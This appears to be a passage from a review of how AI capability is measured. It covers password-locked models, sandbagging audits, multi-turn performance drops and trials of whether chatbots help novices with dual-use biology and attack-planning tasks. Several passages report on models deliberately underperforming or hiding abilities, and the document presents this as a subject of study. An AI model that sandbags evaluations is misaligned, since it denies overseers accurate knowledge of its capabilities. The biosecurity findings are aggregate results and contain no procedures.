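These artificial models are most informative when an elicitation method fails, because researchers know the model has the ability. A success shows less, because researchers trained the lock in and further training may easily remove it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that its models differ from elicitation failures that arise naturally. An ordinary model may fail because it lost track of a long task, misread the request or never learned a necessary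 fact, and no single change would fix all of these.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied how to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It warns that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that hide them because of goals they have developed or their reasoning during the test. The study used ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such hiding would go undetected.

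Researchers also cannot use locked models to estimate how common hidden abilities are, since every locked model has one by design. Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret for ordinary models than for locked ones. Researchers can compare a locked model's score after fine-tuning with its score when given the password, but an ordinary model's better score could mean that the training revealed an ability or that it taught one. If a handful of examples produces a large jump in a complicated skill, the model probably had most of that skill already, but testers can't be as sure if the jump takes thousands of examples.

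### Tasks given in pieces

Real users often begin with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what this does to performance. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering code, database queries, software commands, school mathematics, captions for tables and summaries of documents. They gave each instruction to the models in three ways:

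- In the full condition, the model received the original instruction in one prompt.
- In the concatenated condition, it received the same information in one prompt, reworded and split into bullet points.
- In the sharded condition, it received those points over several turns, at most one at a time.

One of the mathematics problems concerns a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. The model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the sharded condition, it first receives only the question of when he will be ready for a snowball fight, and it receives the numbers in later turns. If it answers before it receives the melting rate, it will give three hours instead of five.

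Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It chose which detail to reveal next and phrased it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or there were no details left to reveal. The researchers ran more than 200,000 of these simulations with 15 models.

Every model did worse on every task in the sharded condition than in the full one, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries for 93% of the full instructions but only 46% of the sharded ones. In the concatenated condition, models kept about 95% of their score in the full condition, so rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

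The models had mostly become less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The 90th-percentile score, which shows what a model achieves when a conversation goes well, fell by 16% on average. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Reducing the randomness in the models' replies did little to make them more consistent.

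The conversations suggest that models tend to attempt a full answer too early, fill in the missing details with guesses, and then build on that answer instead of discarding it. They also seem to give the first and last turns too much weight relative to the middle ones. Long replies make the problem worse because they contain more assumptions, which the model can later confuse with what the user asked for. Splitting an instruction into just two parts caused the problem in both models the researchers tested this way.

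A user can recover much of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with full instructions and 59.1% with sharded ones. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, the score rose to 76.6%, recovering about half of the loss. In the concatenated condition, where no failed conversation preceded the complete list, the score was 90.9%. So someone who notices that a conversation has gone wrong should probably collect the details and paste them into a new one. Experienced users may do this routinely.

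These models date from 2025 or earlier. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones on a different kind of conversation. A simulated user sent up to eight related requests, each complete in itself, so the model never had to piece a task together. A judge model then compared the tested model's reply to the last request with its reply when given that request alone. If the earlier conversation had made no difference, each reply would have won about half the time.

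The reply given in conversation won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. One of the ten models, the small Qwen 3 8B, did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%. The deficit is much smaller than in Laban and colleagues' experiment, but the two are hard to compare because the judge chose the better reply without checking whether either was correct. An older GPT-4 model also wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation, so the tested models never had to recover from their own mistakes.

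Training reduced both problems. Graf and colleagues further trained Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 artificial conversations. Its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by about five points. Training it instead on pairs of better and worse replies, with 20,000 conversations, raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2% and left the MMLU score unchanged, though the win rate stayed below 50% with both methods.

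Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, worked directly on the sharded tasks and made more progress. They first trained models to wait or ask for missing details until they had enough information. Then they used each model as its own teacher. The model answered the whole problem from one prompt, and they trained it to give the same answer at the end of a conversation that supplied the same facts in pieces. The results on school mathematics were as follows:

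| Model | Whole problem in one prompt | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from how models behave in conversation and not from a lack of ability, since nobody taught the models new mathematics from outside. The smallest model's improvement came with a loss of 7.6 points on whole problems. With a little extra training, the models also closed most of the gap on database queries and software commands. All of the models are small, though, so the study does not show how well the method would work on the strongest ones.

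Simple instructions were a poor substitute for training. When Chen and colleagues told five models to wait until the user had stated every necessary value, Phi-4 and OLMo-2 improved by about seven points, but the other three got worse, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 44.7% to 31.3%. Users therefore can't count on better answers from telling a model not to jump to conclusions.

### How a specialist differs from a simulated user

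These experiments show that extra turns can raise or lower performance. The model's score rose in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, where it had the whole task from the start and used later turns to improve its answer. Its score fell in Laban and colleagues' tests, where it had only part of the task at first and used later turns to catch up. A specialist who writes a complete brief and then criticises the result is closer to McFadyen and colleagues' setup, while someone who doesn't yet know which details matter, as is true of many novices, is closer to Laban and colleagues'.

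Laban and colleagues present their simulation as a way to study models, not users. They expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always supplied every necessary fact eventually and never wandered off the subject. This argument is good for careless or inexperienced users but weaker for specialists, because the simulated user also lacked most of the ways a specialist could help. It never said that an answer was wrong, pointed to the faulty step, suggested a better method or started again. The 39% drop is therefore weak evidence of whether experts can get more from a model than a single prompt does.

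Chen and colleagues came slightly closer to a realistic exchange in a small test of one of their trained models, in which a simulated user gave false values and later corrected them. The model got 69.5% of the answers right, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems when the user made no mistakes. This shows that the model could absorb a correction, but the user was correcting its own mistakes, whereas an expert would more often have to find and correct the model's.

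A simulated user can also adapt to the model it is talking to, as experts do. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to question another and rewarded it whenever it provoked a particular failure. In one task, the questioner tried to make the tested model say that its correct answer was wrong. Fixed scripts rarely succeeded with newer models, but the trained questioner succeeded 45% of the time after a few thousand exchanges. This shows that a test with fixed questions can miss behaviour that a persistent questioner finds, and that a model may abandon a right answer under pressure. It doesn't show that an adaptive user can bring out hidden skill, because the experiment looked for weaknesses.

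## Trials of novices on written and computer-based biology tasks

Simulated users can show how extra turns affect a model, but measuring how much the model helps novices requires trials with people. Two 2026 studies had novices work with current models for hours and compared them with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted correct answers to difficult biology problems. Gupta and colleagues asked novices to write plans for a simulated attack and had experts score the plans.

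### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Most of Zhang and colleagues' team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, or at SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and recruited 57 of them in two groups:

- Ten people, mostly with backgrounds outside science, such as English, film and sociology, answered questions over two months. Each person alternated between tasks with models and tasks without.
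- Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer technical tasks. Each typically did one task, either with models or without.

Participants without models could search the web but had to avoid AI features such as Google's automatic summaries. Those with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The tasks came from eight sets:

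| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures | 28 | 1.5 hours |
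| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Computational biology, mostly coding | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten people in the smaller group supplied the results for the first six sets, so most of the study's findings depend on a few individuals. The participants were novices in biology, but some in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. Most of the people doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to try hard.

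The Virology Capabilities Test is the best known of these sets. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience, and 322 survived review. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the format Zhang and colleagues used, the respondent has to pick out every true statement from a set. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1%.

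Virologists averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's questions from their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. But the answer key is the consensus of a few experts, and SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with it on some questions. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by a SecureBio researcher, describes the test as limited because it measures only single-turn conversations.

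### How much the models helped

Novices with models outscored novices without them on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 10.4%. Zhang and colleagues estimate an overall odds ratio of 4.16 and an increase in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

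Their abstract says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, repeats this as "roughly 4x". But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, or 3.6 times the original. The shorthand is more misleading when the starting accuracy is higher. If the internet-only group had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would put the group with models at 81%, only 1.6 times as accurate.

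The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. With a baseline accuracy of 5%, that puts the accuracy of novices with models between 12% and 27%. The uplift (T − H) is clearly positive, but these novices still got most of the problems wrong.

The baseline is low partly because SecureBio removed virology questions from its test if non-experts could answer them by searching the web. Non-experts with web search were therefore bound to do badly on the questions that remained. The uplift on those questions is real, but it would probably be smaller on a random sample of the problems novices meet in practice, because they could solve some of those with a search engine.

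Long-Form Virology shows that the benefit of a model depends on what else participants have. It was the only set where models did not help. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper, and they suspect that this turned the task from finding the right literature into reading it. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the last part.

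The largest gap was on an ABC-Bench task, where participants scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. However, only 15 people did each of the three ABC-Bench tasks, and on one of the other two, everyone in both groups scored zero.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts scored 22.2%. The experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. The experts worked without models or colleagues and had 15 to 30 minutes per question on the question-based sets, whereas novices had at least an hour and a half. Some of the novices' lead may therefore come from having more time.

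### How the novices compared with the models alone

On most sets, the best model scored higher by itself than novices did with several models to choose from:

| Test | Novices with models (T) | Model alone (S) | T − S, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | −18.3 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, full test) | −16.1 |
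| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of the models) | +0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 |

Zhang and colleagues obtained single-prompt scores by giving each model the question in a standard multiple-choice format, with no examples or follow-up. A model with tools and a larger budget should do at least as well. Synergy was therefore negative on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, however high the autonomous score (A) was. On these two tests, the novices would have done better by pasting the question into the best model and submitting its reply, although they had no way of knowing which model was best.

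The tie on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test may overstate how well the novices did relative to the models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of that test's questions when SecureBio ran it. If Zhang and colleagues included Claude Opus 4 in the average and counted refusals as wrong answers, as they did for Long-Form Virology, the 41.1% understates what a model could score if it didn't refuse.

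In Zhang and colleagues' study, the main evidence that interaction helps comes from Humanity's Last Exam. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while models alone averaged 10.7% and the best of them scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks. There are several reasons to doubt this explanation.

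The study used only 18 of these questions, with one participant on each. A score of 27.8% is therefore five right answers, and 21.1% is just under four. The margin of error on five out of 18 runs from about 12% to 51%, which easily includes the best model's score.

Unlike the models, the people could also search the web, commission reports from Deep Research, and spend up to four hours on each question. A model with the same tools might have matched them. Extra attempts might have helped too, as they did on this exam in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments. Beating the single-prompt score therefore doesn't show that the people beat A.

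Some participants also found the exact questions online, since both Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench are public. Zhang and colleagues therefore ended data collection for the exam early, which is one reason the sample is so small. They let LAB-Bench continue because fewer of its questions were online, and asked participants not to look at the answers. With only five correct answers on the exam, one or two lookups could account for the whole lead. The study describes the exam's format as single-choice in one place and short-answer in another, so the people and the models may not have faced the same task.

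Model scores have risen since the trial. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 without a human user. It scored 52.0% on the virology test, 56.2% on the molecular biology test and 64.7% on the human pathogen test, higher than every expert who had taken them. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested on ABC-Bench beat the median expert on all three tasks, and that some got perfect scores on two of them. A novice who copied such a model's answers would now do far better than the participants in this trial, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what novices can achieve today. They do show that people can fall short of the model they are using.

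### What the participants did with the models

To find out why novices fell short, Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the notes that participants wrote after each task. Among participants with access to models, 93.5% used them to look up information and 80.5% asked for a direct answer. At least once, 83.1% tried to verify an answer, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to believe. On one virology question, a participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini and searched the web to resolve the conflict.

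A novice who can't follow the biology may reject right answers as readily as wrong ones, so this checking may not have helped. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation. This is only a correlation, though, and they may have deferred more on questions where the models were obviously confident and correct.

Participants' confidence ratings also suggest that they struggled to recognise right answers. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers a little.

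The wording of the requests may also have mattered. Three of the tests give credit only if the respondent selects every true statement and no false one. The standard prompt told the models to find all the correct statements, whereas a participant might ask which option was best. One participant complained that a model had looked for the best answers instead of all the possible ones. Chang and colleagues similarly found that online workers often gave the model less than the full question.

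Refusals could in theory explain part of the shortfall, because participants whose model refused to answer had to work without it. However, only 10.4% of participants with models described difficulty getting past safeguards. The abstract reports that the other 89.6% had little difficulty, which slightly overstates the data. Their notes showed no sign of difficulty, but some may have met a refusal, switched to another model, and not thought it worth writing down.

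The clearest evidence about sustained use comes from the answers that participants recorded every 30 minutes. On most of the sets, including World Class Biology and the human pathogen test, scores rose over time for participants with models and hardly changed for those without. On Long-Form Virology, though, scores with models fell slightly. Scale AI also reports in its summary that the advantage often grew the longer participants spent on a task.

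A short trial may underestimate uplift. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed some of what these novices eventually got from the models. But the extra hours mostly brought them closer to what the best model could already do in one reply. The novices may have spent that time learning enough to ask the right question or to trust the right answer. If so, the longer interaction improved how they used the model but didn't bring out any ability that a single prompt had missed.

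These tasks were all done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* studied novices in a laboratory and found no significant difference in how many completed the whole workflow with and without LLM assistance.

### Creating a plan and revising one

Questions with a fixed answer leave little room for a person to contribute. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, set a more open task in their July 2026 study. Participants played a fictional attacker and wrote a complete plan in the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear domain. Amazon supplied an unreleased model.

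From more than 2,000 people who registered, the study obtained 527 usable participants. In three of the domains they needed at least one relevant college-level course, but could not have completed a degree in the field. In the nuclear domain there was no minimum. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training, who they thought could not act on a model's guidance, and people with more training, who might manage without it. Within each domain they divided participants into three groups of roughly 45:

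- The control group planned for one day with a search engine and no model.
- The treatment group planned for one day with the model from the start.
- The crossover group planned for one day without the model, then came back for a second day and revised their plans with it.

This design separates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from having the model while creating a plan. Gupta and colleagues measured it by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans written on the first day without the model. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan. They measured it by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same group's first-day plans.

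A pool of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Facilitators first removed remarks that would have revealed the model's involvement. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan, and another joined if they disagreed widely. Technical experts judged whether each part was accurate and complete, and both kinds of expert estimated its chance of success.

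Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, equaled at least 10% of the scale's range, and appeared in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. They confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Biological and nuclear plans showed none, and chemical plans showed some operational but no technical improvement when revised.

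Even the radiological result is not entirely clear, because the study describes the gain there as mainly generative and technical, which seems to conflict with a rule that both comparisons must pass. Before release, Amazon trained the model further and strengthened its content filters, and it reports that the model then no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The biological result does not necessarily contradict the large uplift in biology that Zhang and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues asked narrow questions, many of them chosen because a web search could not answer them. Gupta and colleagues asked for a whole plan and gave the control group six hours with a search engine. They also used a different model, recruited people with some relevant coursework, and ignored gains below 10% of the scale. A model could help a great deal with individual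 questions and still barely change how experts judge the whole plan.

### What the second day shows

The crossover group is the closest either study came to testing a user who already has a draft and spends hours improving it with a model. The first day lasted six hours and the second lasted four. Across the study, participants had 6,829 conversations with the model, or about 19 for each plan written or revised with its help. They evidently split their work across many separate conversations, which may have helped them avoid some of the problems that Laban and colleagues found in long exchanges.

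Revising with the model did not reliably produce better plans than starting with it. The table shows the experts' average estimate of the chance that a plan would get as far as its delivery stage:

| Domain | Technical experts: model from the start | Technical experts: revised with the model | Operational experts: model from the start | Operational experts: revised with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
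| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

In the radiological domain, technical experts judged the revised plans to be worse, even though the writers had spent ten hours on them instead of six. Perhaps the writers kept a weak first draft and used the model to polish it, as the models in Laban and colleagues' study built on their own early mistakes. Operational experts preferred the revised plans in three of the four domains. The groups contained different people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

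The design also had no group that came back for a second day without the model, so revisionist uplift combines the model's help with the benefit of four more hours and a fresh look. If a score rose by 8 points on the second day, and four more hours with a search engine would have added 5, the model contributed 3. Revisionist uplift therefore probably overstates the model's effect. The lack of material uplift in the biological and nuclear domains is more informative, because even extra time and the model together did not produce a gain that met the standard. Generative uplift doesn't have this problem, since everyone in that comparison had one day.

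Gupta and colleagues did not ask the model to write a plan by itself, so their study cannot show whether the participants added anything to what the model could do alone. They had experts rate the model's instruction in a sample of conversations. The experts judged it at or above expert level in 69% of chemical conversations, 68% of radiological ones, 26% of nuclear ones and 19% of biological ones. The chemical and radiological figures are almost identical, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift, a difference that a tester who judged the model by its answers alone would not have expected.

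## Trials of novices at the laboratory bench

A novice with a good plan still has to carry it out. Biologists rely partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. A chatbot may not be able to pass this on in text. In 2025, Active Site, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI can do in biology, ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. The models made much less difference at the bench than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where novices with models gave more than three times as many right answers as novices without them, although participants in both studies used the same generation of models.

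### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It divided them at random into two groups:

- The internet group (76 people) could use search engines, YouTube and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. Software blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.
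- The model group (77 people) had all of this plus any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of their five tasks formed the core of the workflow: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing a harmless virus. The other two were dispensing tiny volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA. The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked.

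*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the full account of the trial, describes several precautions against bias. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the participants started. The staff who judged the work saw coded samples, so they did not know which group had produced them.

The chatbots could not do physical lab work, so their autonomous score (A) on these tasks was zero and synergy was equal to uplift (T − H).

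Completing the core tasks does not show that a participant could build a virus from start to finish. The trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it gave participants ready-made plasmids for the virus task, so someone who had failed to assemble DNA could still attempt it.

### What the participants achieved

Four people in the model group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The table shows the share of each group that succeeded:

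| Task | Model group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Measuring out liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759, meaning that if the models had made no difference, the model group would have done at least this well about three times out of four.

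The clearest sign of help was in the task of growing cells, where the P value was 0.059, just short of the usual standard of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This second result is weaker than it looks because it leaves out people who gave up, who may have differed between the groups. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a fluke, and they tested only for a benefit. Testing for harm as well would have roughly doubled the P values.

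The model group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Working faster is enough to raise the success rate when there is a deadline, so a longer trial might have shown a smaller gap between the groups on this task. It might also have shown a larger gap on the harder tasks, where the model group had often got further without finishing.

To measure this partial progress, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the correct ones. A larger share of the model group reached each step except the final step of assembling DNA. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

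The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few extra people who start a task can put their group ahead at every later step. Still, the pattern fits a model that helps novices start a task but often fails to help them finish it.

### What the trial leaves possible

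The trial had too few successes to estimate the effect on the whole workflow precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting novices' chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% probability would take roughly 350 people per group, more than four times as many as took part.

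The researchers therefore ran a further, unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with AI models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range and about one chance in seven that the AI models don't help at all.

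For a task that 20% of novices can do with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% could do it with a model. The interval runs from 15%, which would mean the model hinders novices, to 52%, which would mean most of them succeed. A gain as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found on written questions looks unlikely given this interval, though a prediction about new tasks based on only five is bound to be rough.

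In the same analysis, the ratio for completing the three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio is above 1 even though fewer people in the model group completed those tasks, because the analysis also uses results from the tasks where that group did better. The planned comparison shows no sign of a benefit, though it does not show that the models were useless, and the combined analysis indicates a probable but modest benefit.

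The result still surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks:

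| Forecasters | Internet group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were wrong mainly about how many people would succeed. Overall, the forecasters expected the models to raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points. The trial rules out a gain that large, since its interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. But the forecasters also expected the success rate to slightly more than double, which the trial does not rule out, because doubling a very low rate adds only a few points. Virologists were the least accurate of the three groups, though the comparison is rough because there were only 17 of them. They may have underestimated how hard procedures familiar to them are for a beginner.

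### How much of the failure was bad advice

Before the trial, the models had done well on written tests of biology, and one had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. One explanation for the disappointing result is that the models gave sound advice but the novices lacked the skill to follow it. The DNA task at first seemed to support this. Participants had to choose from a bank of 17 pieces of DNA and decide how to join them, which they could do on a computer, before assembling them by hand. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 produced the correct plasmids.

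Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded each participant by the DNA used in their last attempt.

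| Stage reached by the model group | Original coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|
| In the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not coded | 29 |
| Produced the correct plasmids | 12 | 12 |

Under the new coding, many of the failures began at an earlier stage. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not succeed. Under the original coding, four of them had the wrong materials and the other 44 apparently failed later. Under the new coding, 31 of the 48 had a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 failed with a workable one. The conversations also show that the models frequently gave wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill alone can no longer explain most of these failures.

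Among the people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied. Good advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance, because the 29 were not a random sample. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful or more able, and so better at the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway, and that the success rate could be as high as 41%.

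If the 31 people with a bad plan had been given a good one, the total number of successes could have been anywhere from 12 out of 60, if none of them succeeded, to 43, if all of them did. If they had succeeded at the same rate as the other 29, about 13 more would have succeeded, for a total of 25. Only a trial that gave correct plans to a random half of the participants could show which total is closest to the truth.

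Because the new coding uses each participant's last attempt, someone who started with a good plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a bad one would count as having had a bad plan. If this happened often, the coding overstates how many failures were due to planning.

Wrong advice is also only a partial explanation for the lack of uplift. The internet group had no models, yet only 14 of its 76 members succeeded at assembling DNA. The models' mistakes were probably more a missed chance to help than a cause of worse results, since a better model could have given people the answer outright in this part of the task.

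If results on the other tasks had stayed the same, even perfect advice on this task would not have produced many more complete successes. Only 14 of the 77 people in the model group produced the virus, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks. Participants might have had more time for the virus if they had spent less on assembling DNA, but the reanalysis covers only one task and leaves the difficulty of the others largely unexplained.

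### Newer models and poorly written requests

The models' mistakes in 2025 included recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle low-quality prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial with better models could find more uplift, but this prediction is untested.

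The result on low-quality prompts is relevant to whether single-prompt scores underestimate models. Specialists usually write benchmark questions, and they use the right terms and include the relevant details. Novices often do neither. Suppose, using invented figures, that an older model gets 60% of well-written questions right but only 20% of badly written ones, and that a newer model gets 70% and 60%. The newer model would score only slightly better on a benchmark, but a novice who writes bad prompts would get three times as many correct answers from it. A benchmark could therefore miss the change that matters most to beginners. S could also overstate what novices get from one model while being fairly accurate for the next.

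After Parry and colleagues told them the results of the 2025 trial, the forecasters expected little change. They predicted that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many people had worked from a bad plan, so they may have blamed too much of the failure on poor manual skill, which better models would do less to fix than they would bad plans.

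Newer models still make serious mistakes on harder versions of this work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design a complete DNA-assembly experiment and write its protocol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, passed 27% of the protocol tasks. This is compatible with the finding of Rodriguez and colleagues, because designing a whole experiment is harder than choosing from a bank of 17 pieces. But it suggests that a novice who moved from the trial's simplified task to a realistic one would again get bad advice.

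According to *BenchBench-Cloning*, a failed answer usually reads like a complete and well-reasoned plan, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistake. With ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once. A specialist who could recognise the good answers might therefore get a workable protocol for up to 72% of the tasks, while a novice who picked an answer at random would do no better than the model's first attempt. Experts could plausibly get much better results from a model than novices do on such tasks, but the benchmark did not test this with people.

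### A pilot study at Los Alamos

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a more favourable result, but it had too few participants to be strong evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a procedure that took three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

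On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The study reports three successes in the group without it, but its description of the second attempts implies two.

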